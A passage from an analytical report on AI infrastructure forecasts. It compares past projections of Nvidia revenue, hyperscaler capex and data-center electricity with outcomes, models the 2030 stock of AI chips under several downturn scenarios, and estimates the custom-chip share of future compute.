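| Feb 2026 | 2027 | 11 | $311bn | $393bn* | 1.26 |
| May 2026 | 2027 | 8 | $343bn | $393bn* | 1.14 |

The outcome for fiscal 2027 is the sum of $272 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the first three quarters and about $121 billion estimated for the fourth. The estimate assumes that data centers will provide 93 percent of the $130 billion in total revenue that Nvidia expects for the fourth quarter, as they did in the third (Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026)). AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an accounting investigation by the US securities regulator, so these figures could change.

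Analysts' forecasts for Nvidia get more accurate as year-end approaches, but forecasts made equally far ahead haven't improved over the years. Eight months before year-end, they were 10 percent too low in 2024 and 14 percent too low in 2026. In May 2024, the highest forecast for fiscal 2026 was $189.9 billion, according to Visible Alpha's *Data Center Revenue Growth Continues* (2024), which was still less than Nvidia earned.

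### Forecasts of capital spending

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected hyperscalers' capex to grow about 20 percent that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew more than 50 percent in each year. The bank thought 2026 capex could exceed the $527 billion consensus by up to $200 billion, but even that would have been too low.

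Analysts have revised their 2027 estimates even more. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) found that capex estimates for fiscal 2027 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had risen by an average of 183 percent since analysts first made them. The average revision over the past decade was 33 percent. So first estimates tended to be low before the AI boom too, but by much less.

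### The 2024 dispute over AI's electricity use

In early 2024, the IEA projected that AI data centers would use 90 TWh of electricity in 2026. In March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis argued in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that this figure was far too low. They had counted the chips that suppliers were preparing to make and calculated how much power those chips would need.

They equated 90 TWh with about 10 GW of IT power, enough for 7.3 million H100s. In their worked example, servers draw 80 percent of their capacity on average, and overhead such as cooling adds 25 percent. These adjustments cancel out, so 10 GW of IT capacity uses about 88 TWh a year. They expected AI capacity to pass 10 GW by early 2025 and reach about 40 GW in 2026.

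Later data support SemiAnalysis. The IEA's own later growth rates imply that AI servers used about 92 TWh in 2024 and 138 TWh in 2025, including overhead. AI's electricity use therefore reached the level projected for 2026 two years early. If it grows another 50 percent in 2026, it will reach about 207 TWh, 2.3 times the projection. The IEA may have defined AI data centers differently in 2024, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

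The capacity forecasts also look accurate. By the start of 2025, about 7 million H100e of chips had been sold, which would need roughly 10 GW of IT power. By the end of 2026, all chips sold should need about 50 GW and those running about 40 GW, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation.

The forecasts for 2030 also differ. Patel and colleagues expected data centers of all kinds to use 4.5 percent of the world's electricity by then, while the IEA's November 2026 forecast implies about 3 percent.

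### Why Dean was right about chips and wrong about power

Dean's power and compute forecasts for the end of 2025 came from the same model, but the power forecast was half of Epoch AI's estimate. Both power figures are meant to cover the whole data center at full load, but they include different allowances for everything other than the chips.

| Power for each chip | Rated power | Dean, whole data center | Epoch AI, whole data center |
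|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1,750 W |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 1,700 W | 3,000 W |

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, whereas Dean in effect multiplied by 1.4. That difference alone makes Dean's power estimate too low by a factor of about 1.75, and the underestimate of chip sales accounts for most of the remaining error.

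Epoch AI's 30 GW is also an estimate, and its multiplier is based on one type of server. But Patel and colleagues had reached nearly the same figure for the H100 a year before Dean's forecast. They allowed 700 watts for the chip, 575 for its share of the server and 114 for storage, management and the wider network. That totals 1,389 watts, so Dean's 1,000 watts is too low even for the IT equipment. Adding 25 percent for cooling and other overhead gives about 1,740 watts.

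The error did not affect Dean's compute forecast, because power wasn't a limit in the model. Dean predicted 18 million H100e "available", slightly less than the 20 million sold but slightly more than the 16 million probably running. In January 2026 the forecast would have seemed too high, because *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, reported just over 15 million H100e sold. That total later rose mainly because Epoch AI added sales from the last quarter of 2025, about 4.5 million H100e.

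Dean also benefited from two errors that partly canceled out. The model overestimated the stock at the start of 2025, at 8.5 million H100e when Epoch AI's figures imply about 7 million, and underestimated the compute added that year, at 11 million H100e instead of about 13 million. Dean's next forecast, 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, looks less accurate because cumulative sales are on track to reach about 53 million. About 40 million of those would be running, so the forecast is still good if "available" means operating.

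Dean also came close on the leading company's compute, forecasting average use of 1 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e over the year, which implies an average of 0.9 to 1.0 million.

### S&P Global's upgrade

In October 2025, S&P Global's *AI infrastructure* (2025) estimated that the AI infrastructure market would generate more than $250 billion in revenue that year. The final figure was $337 billion, according to S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026), published in May. The firm also raised its estimate of total revenue through 2030 by 25 percent, to $4.8 trillion.

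S&P Global had widened its definition in the meantime to include cloud services that run on custom chips such as Amazon's Trainium. This explains little of the increase, because the whole category of rented AI computing came to only $20 billion in 2025, and the total without it would still have been $317 billion.

S&P Global's upgrade raised the level of its forecast more than the growth rate. If the earlier forecast started from about $250 billion, the 2025 figure rose by around a third and the multi-year total by a quarter. S&P Global now expects 28 percent annual growth, far below recent rates.

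### Forecasts that were too high

Some early claims about data-center electricity were much too high. Patel and colleagues criticized alarmists for repeating an old worst-case scenario in which data centers would use 7,933 TWh in 2030, or 24 percent of the world's electricity. That scenario dates from before AI chips were widespread and relied partly on forecasts of internet traffic. The IEA now expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030.

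In early 2024, Elon Musk said that the AI compute coming online seemed to be growing tenfold every six months, or 100-fold a year. Even in the 2023 rush for H100s, additions grew only about 6-fold a year. Musk also expected that in 2025 there wouldn't be enough electricity to run all the chips. A lack of power delayed some chips, but the operating stock still grew quickly.

The AI 2027 scenario probably overestimated how much compute the largest training runs would use. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute growth mostly on pace, but its best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The group was grading its own forecast, and it stressed that companies disclose very little about training compute.

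Construction schedules also tend to be too optimistic. About a quarter of the data-center capacity that Sightline Climate expected in 2025 was late, and the first part of Nebius's New Jersey site took more than twice as long as planned.

Analysts underestimated the industry's total spending, even though companies finished individual projects later than they had expected. This can happen because companies keep adding new projects and enlarging old ones, as Microsoft did when it expanded its delayed site in Wisconsin.

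### Why did most forecasts run low?

Extrapolation explains some of the misses in 2023 and 2024, but later analysts would have done better by extrapolating more. The table tests the simple rule that capex will grow at the same rate as in the previous year. The spending totals come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and Goldman Sachs's consensus growth rates are assumed to apply to the same companies.

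| Year | Actual capex | Simple rule | Ratio for the rule | Ratio for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154bn | $193bn | 0.8 | – |
| 2024 | $241bn | $149bn | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | $416bn | $377bn | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | $777bn* | $718bn | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The simple rule was more accurate than the analysts' forecasts for 2025 and 2026, when analysts expected growth to slow sharply but it sped up. But the rule did badly at turning points and would have missed both the dip in 2023 and the surge in 2024.

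Treating supply plans as limits also made forecasts too low. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity 1.6x a year, but built faster in response to customers' orders. Dean assumed TSMC would beat its plan, and that forecast was slightly too high but closer than the plan. Chip fabs take much longer to add than packaging lines, so TSMC's wafer plans for 2027 and 2028 are probably much firmer limits.

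Suppliers have good reason to set financial targets they can beat, since investors punish a miss, and this caution has directly affected forecasts. S&P Global said that its earlier forecast had relied on vendors' financial guidance, which the leading vendors consistently beat. Nvidia, for example, expected total revenue of $108 billion for its third quarter of fiscal 2027 and reported $115.8 billion, 7 percent more.

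That caution may be fading. Nvidia said in its second-quarter results that it expected revenue to grow about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 44 percent (Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*). Forecasters who rely on Nvidia's guidance now start from a much higher growth rate, so they have less reason to expect another large surprise.

General pessimism about AI is a weaker explanation. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 described by the AI Futures Project, respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. But they overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, predicting 88 percent when the actual top score was 81 percent.

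### What do these errors say about 2027 to 2030?

Forecasts can be low several years in a row without being biased. Suppose that each year capex has a 75 percent chance of growing 60 percent and a 25 percent chance of falling 30 percent. An analyst who knows these odds should forecast the average outcome, which is growth of about 38 percent. On average, that forecast will be too low in three years out of four and far too high in the other.

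This explains only part of the record. In the same example, an analyst who forecast 20 percent growth would have to put the risk of a fall at 44 percent every year. The chance of three good years in a row would then be only 17 percent. Analysts were probably too cautious, but three years from a single boom are too little evidence to tell by how much.

A modest upward correction to forecasts for 2027 is reasonable because companies have already ordered much of the equipment. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for hyperscaler capex that year, which Goldman Sachs also considers likely to be too low. If analysts underestimate spending by the same factor of 1.3 to 1.5 as before, it would reach $1.4 to $1.6 trillion, close to TrendForce's forecast. Part of any increase would pay for higher memory prices, so the number of chips would rise by less than spending.

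Forecasts for 2030 differ too widely for past forecasting errors to show which is right. S&P Global expects AI infrastructure revenue of $1.2 trillion, while Intersect360 Research's *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* (2026) forecasts just over $520 billion, although both put the 2025 market at $300 billion or more. The lower figure looks doubtful because Nvidia's data-center revenue is already running at $430 billion a year. The consensus forecast for capital expenditure shows a similar sudden slowdown, with spending almost flat from 2027 to 2030.

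Those forecasts may be too low, but spending has less room to exceed forecasts than it had in 2023. The four largest spenders now put about 90 percent of the cash they generate into capex. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027, within the 2 to 5 percent range where earlier technology buildouts peaked.

The correction for spending forecasts also shouldn't be applied to forecasts in H100e. Dean's is the only H100e forecast in the scorecard, and it missed by about 10 percent in a year when analysts underestimated capex growth by more than 50 percentage points. Multiplying the 2030 compute forecasts by 1.3 or 1.5 would correct for an error they may not contain.

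## What happens to the stock if investment or demand falls?

If AI spending halved in 2027 and then stayed flat, the world would have about 220 million H100e at the end of 2030. That is nearly four times the 2026 stock, but far below the 0.6 to 1.3 billion that research groups forecast. The stock would shrink by 2030 only if spending fell by about two-thirds and stayed there until the chips bought in 2026 wore out, or if chip production stopped.

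### A worked example

This illustrative example starts with 60 million H100e at the end of 2026, 40 million of them added that year. These round numbers are somewhat above the estimates of 53 million and 33 million derived from Epoch AI's data. Chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a flat budget buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before.

| Million H100e | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
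|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending: added in the year | 40 | 52 | 68 | 88 | 114 |
| Flat spending: stock at year-end | 60 | 112 | 180 | 267 | 382 |
| Spending halved in 2027, then flat: added in the year | 40 | 26 | 34 | 44 | 57 |
| Spending halved in 2027, then flat: stock at year-end | 60 | 86 | 120 | 164 | 221 |

Even after the halving, annual additions pass their 2026 level again in 2029 because each dollar buys much more compute by then. Starting from 53 and 33 million instead would lower both 2030 results by about a sixth.

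The IEA's electricity forecast implies a stock of 0.2 to 0.3 billion H100e in 2030. In this example, the stock would be that small only if spending fell sharply, yet the IEA treats its forecast as a continuation of the boom.

The size of the stock depends heavily on when the cut happens. Companies have already ordered much of their equipment for 2027, so a downturn is more likely after that year. If spending rose 37 percent in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects for the four largest spenders, and halved in 2028, the stock would reach about 316 million by the end of 2030.

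The example so far ignores retirements and higher memory prices. The next table includes both and assumes that every chip retires at the same age. If memory contract prices rise as TrendForce forecasts, a server could cost up to 15 percent more in 2027. A harsher assumption is that higher prices cancel the whole 30 percent gain in cost-effectiveness that year.

| Change to the example | Flat spending (million H100e in 2030) | Spending halved (million H100e in 2030) |
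|---|---|---|
| None | 382 | 221 |
| Chips last five years | 362 | 201 |
| Chips last four years | 322 | 161 |
| Servers cost 15 percent more from 2027 | 340 | 200 |
| No gain in cost-effectiveness in 2027 | 308 | 184 |
| No gain in 2027, and chips last four years | 248 | 124 |

The worst combination removes 35 to 44 percent of the 2030 stock, but still leaves twice as much compute as in 2026. Cost-effectiveness matters about as much as spending. If cost-effectiveness never improved after 2026, flat spending would lead to a stock of 220 million H100e, the same as if the budget were halved and cost-effectiveness improved normally.

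Memory prices are unlikely to stay high for long if spending collapses. SK Hynix has an operating margin of 80 percent, so it could cut prices substantially if orders fell sharply. If a slump made compute a fifth cheaper than the example assumes, halved spending would bring the stock to about 260 million H100e.

### When would the stock shrink?

The stock shrinks when retirements exceed additions. If chips last a fixed number of years and become 30 percent more cost-effective annually, this happens when:

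spending this year < spending when the retiring chips were bought ÷ 1.3^(chip life in years)

If hardware lasts four years, the stock would shrink only if spending fell below 35 percent of its level four years earlier. The threshold is 46 percent of spending three years earlier for a three-year life, and 27 percent of spending five years earlier for a five-year life.

The stock is very unlikely to shrink before 2030 because few chips will be old enough to retire. Manufacturers had sold only about 2 million H100e by the end of 2023. If chips last four years, only those will have retired by the end of 2027. For the stock to fall that year, additions would have to be 96 percent below the flat-spending case. The 40 million H100e from 2026 would not retire until 2030. A crash in the early 2030s would be more likely to shrink the stock, because the much larger purchases of 2027 and 2028 would then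 be wearing out.

Owners could also switch chips off, but weak demand alone gives them little reason to. Patel's cost figures imply that electricity makes up only about 10 cents of the $1.40 hourly cost of an H100. Most of the rest is the purchase price, which the owner can't recover by turning the chip off, so renting it out cheaply would lose less money. Where power is scarce, owners may scrap old chips early to make room for new ones, but this increases the compute at the site.

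### Weak revenue

The October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) contains the most detailed scenario of an AI bust. In that scenario, investors lose confidence because AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than expected. The IMF does not call the scenario a forecast or give it a probability, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

Press accounts disagree about the size of the damage:

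- 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) reports that global GDP would be 1.1 percent lower by 2028 and US output 1.8 percent lower.
- 凤凰网, relaying the Wall Street Journal, has global growth in 2028 falling by up to 1.3 percentage points.
- 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*, gives maximum declines of 0.4 points for GDP, 1.3 for investment and 0.6 for consumption. These may cover only the direct effects of unwinding AI investment.

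Investment of all kinds is about a quarter of world output, so the 1.3 percent drop in investment in the IMF scenario is about 0.3 percent of output. Epoch AI estimates that AI capex is approaching 1 percent of output. Even if the whole drop came from AI capex, AI capex would fall by roughly a third from its 2026 level. In the example, cutting spending by a third in 2027 and keeping it flat afterwards gives about 275 million H100e in 2030. Halving spending is a more severe cut than this reading of the IMF scenario implies.

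Investment could also fall while AI is succeeding. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that tougher competition could lower expected profits even if AI raised productivity. Customers would then keep existing chips busy, but the chips' owners would have less money and less reason to buy more.

A drop in AI investment could hurt hyperscalers' other businesses. *Progress and peril*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes investment, driven partly by hyperscaler capex, as an important reason for unexpectedly strong US growth. If that growth disappeared, hyperscalers would earn less from advertising and ordinary cloud services, which fund much of their capex.

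### Tighter credit

Hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, according to Georgieva's *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). In an IMF scenario from October 2025, a moderate fall in AI stocks combined with tighter financial conditions lowered global growth by 0.4 percent relative to the baseline, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026).

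On its own, a credit squeeze would probably stop spending from growing rather than halve it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft generate nearly as much cash from their operations as they plan to spend in 2026. If lenders turned them away, they could keep spending close to that level by suspending dividends and share buybacks. Smaller cloud companies that depend on debt would have to cut back, so the stock would end up a little below the flat-spending case of about 380 million H100e.

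Governments may not be able to limit the economic damage. 葛 reports that the IMF's Athanasios Vamvakidis said there was little room for more public spending and that central banks would stay focused on inflation unless the shock was deflationary.

### A policy-led slowdown

Technology stocks fell after Democratic wins in the November 2026 US elections, partly because investors feared controls on AI and data centers, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). The article connects the sell-off to the IMF's bust scenario, which does not model specific regulations. The IEA's Headwinds scenario is the closest published case with numbers, and local bottlenecks are one of several causes of slower growth in it.

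Suppose new rules blocked half of the AI capacity that the United States would otherwise add from 2028 on, and none of it moved abroad. If the country would have received 50 to 75 percent of the world's new capacity, global additions would fall by 25 to 38 percent. With flat spending, the 2030 stock would be about 280 to 315 million H100e. In practice, companies would send some of the chips to other countries or to sites that already had permits.

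### War in the Gulf or over Taiwan

AI investment has kept growing even though a war in the Middle East has already put the buildout under some strain. Oil stayed above $100 a barrel, but strong AI investment offset the energy shock, and the IMF slightly raised its 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 percent (Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

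That forecast assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). 中财网 reports that global growth in 2026 could be 0.5 percentage points lower if the war got worse and oil stayed expensive. AI companies can absorb higher electricity prices fairly easily, but a bigger danger is that inflation keeps interest rates high while they need to borrow.

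A conflict over Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips itself, because most of TSMC's fabs are there. In an extreme case, where spending is flat in 2027 and the world gets no new AI chips from the start of 2028, the stock would peak at 112 million H100e. It would then shrink slowly, to about 92 million at the end of 2030 if chips last five years.

The real loss would be smaller, since Samsung, Chinese manufacturers and TSMC's plants in Arizona could keep producing chips. Owners would also run old chips longer if they couldn't replace them. Still, a long interruption to production in Taiwan could reduce the stock more than any of the financial scenarios.

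| Cause | Published scenario | Assumption in the example | Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak revenue | Global GDP 1.1 percent lower by 2028 | Spending cut by a third in 2027, then flat | 275 |
| Tighter credit | Global growth 0.4 percent lower | Flat spending, or slightly less | Up to 380 |
| Policy | IEA Headwinds: about 700 TWh for all data centers in 2035 | Half of new US capacity blocked from 2028 | 280–315 |
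| Gulf war worsens | Global growth 0.5 points lower in 2026 | Flat spending, if interest rates stay high | 380 |
| Taiwan conflict | – | No new chips from 2028 | 92–112 |

### Longer lead times

Growth could slow even without a shock. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much revenue it brings, and then decide on the next one.

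Larger expansions of AI compute take longer to complete. A company can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about half a year, but a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry may need a new chip fab, which takes four to five years. Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, so investors wait longer to learn whether the previous expansion paid off.

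Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, the stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The five-year delay is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each gives a delay of about two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the lead times accumulate, and also mentions a figure of eight months per tenfold increase.

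The expected slowdown has not appeared. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, triple the 2025 amount, which is well above the 2.2x trend. Cloud companies have also committed money years ahead without waiting for results. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors could decide sooner if there were better evidence of AI's economic value, and that builders can work faster, as xAI did with its first Colossus data center.

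Long lead times could also make a bust worse. If companies order several years of equipment before they know what the last batch will earn, they may still receive chips after demand has weakened. The stock would then keep growing for a while, and the later cut in orders would be deeper.

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis gives a simpler reason to expect a slowdown. The leading developers have been growing their compute about 4x a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once that share stops rising, keeping up this pace would require total capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. Even just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 or 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

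### Is the industry building too much?

The spending figures look worrying. In the third quarter of 2026, capex exceeded operating cash flow at three of the four largest spenders. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. That is no more than Brockman said OpenAI would spend on compute in 2026, so investors have to cover its other costs.

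Investors have shown some doubt too. In October, worries about borrowing costs and AI developers' profits pushed down semiconductor stocks and CoreWeave's bonds. Two Australian data-center companies paused plans to go public, 凤凰网 reports.

Customers still seem to want more compute than they can get. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI, whereas a glut should make them fall. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

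Rental prices are better evidence than cash flow of whether the existing chips are needed, but cash flow shows whether companies can afford to keep buying at the same rate. The industry may have too few chips today and still be unable to finance the growth that forecasts for 2030 assume.

The evidence of strong demand has two weaknesses. The rental prices and Anthropic's figures date from May, and by the end of 2026 the year's purchases will have more than doubled the stock. Second, investors' money funds some of the demand. Georgieva points out that hyperscalers invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from the same hyperscalers. If investors pulled back, those developers would have to rent less, even if their customers stayed.

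Memory was still scarce in the autumn, even after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders, so overbuilding looks unlikely to be a problem yet. The risk is greater from 2028, when the capacity ordered during the shortage will be running and the largest companies will depend more on borrowing.

### The dot-com comparison

The stock of AI chips would probably outlast a collapse in new orders. The usual comparison is the late 1990s internet boom, and the IMF (2025) noted that optimism about a new technology was again raising share prices, investment and consumer spending. During the 1990s boom, telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than customers needed. After the crash they laid much less, but the existing fiber stayed in the ground and later became useful.

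The comparison with fiber fails because fiber can stay in use for decades, while AI chips may last only four to six years. If AI demand took ten years to recover, most of the chips bought during the boom would be out of use by then. Much of the fiber also sat unused, whereas rental prices for AI chips were rising in 2026.

The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* reports that the IMF expected AI stocks to be less overvalued than internet stocks were, because today's companies have stronger earnings. But Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centers and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than went to railways, the electricity grid or the internet.

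In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a dot-com-style bust was possible but less likely to cause a systemic crisis (Business Recorder, 2025). Since then, the largest companies, which had paid for most of the buildout with their own cash, have begun spending more cash than they generate. A bust in 2028 would therefore cause lenders larger losses than one in 2025 would have.

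## What share of the 2030 fleet will be custom chips rather than Nvidia GPUs?

Custom chips will probably provide 35 to 50 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030, up from about a quarter at the end of 2025. Nvidia's share would fall from about two-thirds to roughly 45 to 55 percent. These are rough estimates, because the published forecasts count chips, servers or revenue instead of compute, and most stop in 2027 or 2028.

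### Why large buyers design their own chips

A custom chip, or ASIC, is an accelerator that a company designs or commissions for its own use. Examples include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia and OpenAI's Jalapeno, which began shipping in mid-2026. The company usually hires a partner, such as Broadcom or Marvell, to help turn the design into a product.

The main attraction of custom chips is avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. A TPU v7 costs Google less than a third as much per H100e as a B300 costs Nvidia's customers. The real saving is smaller because Google also has to pay its own chip designers. It may also pay for memory separately, since *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) says that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers.

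A buyer can also fit a custom chip to its own models. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Jalapeno can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU and outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at answering users. But Broadcom sells Jalapeno, and Nvidia is already replacing Blackwell with Rubin. Tan claimed only that Jalapeno was comparable to Rubin on OpenAI's workloads.

Having an alternative also helps buyers negotiate prices with Nvidia and other suppliers. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) describes how Google brought in the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, which charges less than Broadcom, for part of its TPU v8 series.

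In return, buyers give up Nvidia's software. Most AI code runs on Nvidia GPUs with little extra work, while custom chips need "significant software plumbing", according to Counterpoint Research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of the AI chip mentions it tracks in this year's research papers. That shows which chips researchers know how to use, but it is weak evidence about the large AI companies, which publish less of their best work.

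Custom chips are also less flexible. If AI models change, a chip designed for the old ones may lose its advantage, and its owner will find it harder to rent out than a GPU.

### The split depends on the measure

Nvidia chips account for over 60 percent of total compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's chips make up much of the rest. *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022 and that about three-quarters of Google's share comes from TPUs. TPUs therefore provide about 19 percent of the world's compute. Amazon's chips add 6 to 9 percent, depending on whether Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 or the 2.5 million that Epoch AI first estimated.

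Counting chips gives a very different share from counting dollars. A B300 and a TPU v6e each count as one chip, but the B300 is 2.7 times as fast and costs more than ten times as much. The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of chips sold in the third quarter of 2025.

| Measure | Google and Amazon | Nvidia | AMD and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.36 million (50%) | 1.03 million (38%) | 0.31 million (12%) |
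| Compute | 1.18 million H100e (30%) | 2.37 million H100e (61%) | 0.33 million H100e (9%) |
| Rated chip power | 0.61 GW (29%) | 1.27 GW (60%) | 0.23 GW (11%) |
| Purchase cost | $5.9 billion (11%) | $39.5 billion (77%) | $5.8 billion (11%) |

Custom chips made up half of the market or a ninth in the same three months, depending on the measure. Their shares of compute and power were nearly the same, because custom chips and Nvidia GPUs were about equally energy-efficient. If the Trainium estimate is too high by a ratio of 2.5 to 1.4, the custom share falls to 45 percent of chips and 27 percent of compute.

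TPUs had not clearly gained share by the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments had grown about 2.5-fold in a year, roughly as fast as the total compute added worldwide, which would leave TPUs at about a fifth of new compute. Their share was probably lower in the second quarter, before shipments doubled.

Revenue suggests that custom chips have started to gain on Nvidia's GPUs. Broadcom (2026) reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter to 2 August, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, and expected $21.7 billion for the next quarter. The expected revenue would be about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue for nearly the same three months, up from 11 percent a year before. Broadcom's figures include network chips, which made up about a quarter of its AI revenue in the August quarter.

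### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

In January 2026, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* projected that nearly 28 percent of AI servers shipped that year would use custom chips. I-Connect007's article of the same title puts the GPU share at 69.7 percent.

Later forecasts are much higher. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (October 2026) projects that shipments of custom chips will more than double to 15.3 million in 2027 and overtake GPUs for the first time. Nvidia would ship 9.1 million chips, 18 percent more than in 2026, and Google 8.0 million, 134 percent more. Counterpoint Research had expected custom chip shipments to pass 15 million and overtake GPU shipments in 2028, a year later than DIGITIMES projects.

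In November, DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecast that Google would also pass Nvidia in servers in 2027, with TPU servers making up over 40 percent of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped. Nvidia could still ship more chips if each of its servers holds more. Google's 8.0 million chips would be about four per server.

Only one of these forecasts reaches 2030. DIGITIMES Asia's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) projects that packaging GPUs will bring in over 40 percent more revenue that year than packaging custom chips. Custom chips would then account for at most 42 percent of the combined total. Packaging revenue is a better guide to compute than chip revenue because it leaves out Nvidia's margin. But the forecast dates from December 2025, before several of the largest TPU orders.

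All the shares below are for yearly flows.

| Source | Date | Year | Measure | Custom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Jan 2026 | 2026 | AI servers | 28% |
| DIGITIMES | Oct 2026 | 2026 (implied) | High-end accelerators | 46% |
| DIGITIMES | Oct 2026 | 2027 | High-end accelerators | 59% |
| DIGITIMES | Nov 2026 | 2027 | AI servers | Over 40% for Google alone |
| Broadcom and Nvidia guidance | Aug–Sept 2026 | 2027 | The two companies' AI revenue | 15% |
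| Counterpoint Research | Jan 2026 | 2028 | Chips | Over 50% |
| DIGITIMES Asia | Dec 2025 | 2030 | Packaging revenue | Up to 42% |

The revenue row compares Broadcom's target for its 2027 fiscal year with Nvidia's guidance. According to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026), Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to double to $115 billion that year and double again to $230 billion the next. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 70 percent, which would bring its data-center revenue to around $670 billion. Broadcom's share of the two companies' combined revenue would rise only from 13 to 15 percent. For Nvidia's revenue to grow this much while its shipments rise 18 percent, it would have to earn about 44 percent more per chip, including the networking sold with each chip.

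A share of chips can be converted to a share of compute if the relative speed of the chips is known:

custom share of compute = c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × r)

Here c is the custom share of chips, and r is the speed of the average GPU divided by the speed of the average custom chip. In the third quarter of 2025, r was about 2.6. With DIGITIMES's 59 percent for 2027, the formula gives:

| Average GPU compared with average custom chip | Custom share of new compute in 2027 |
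|---|---|
| 2.6 times as fast | 35% |
| 2 times as fast | 42% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 49% |
| Equally fast | 59% |

Google's TPU v7 is 2.5 times as fast as the v6e, and Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B300. If both companies switch at the same pace, the performance ratio between Nvidia and custom chips will stay near its 2025 level. The ratio would shrink if Tan is right that Google's newest chip, the TPU 8i, performs about as well as Rubin. Slower chips from Amazon and others make equal performance unlikely, so 35 to 49 percent is a reasonable range for the custom share in 2027.

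### Nvidia's early claim on wafers

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and nearly all custom chips, so their designers compete for the same production lines. The interviewer in the March 2026 podcast said that, by Dylan Patel's figures, Nvidia would have more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafer capacity by 2027.

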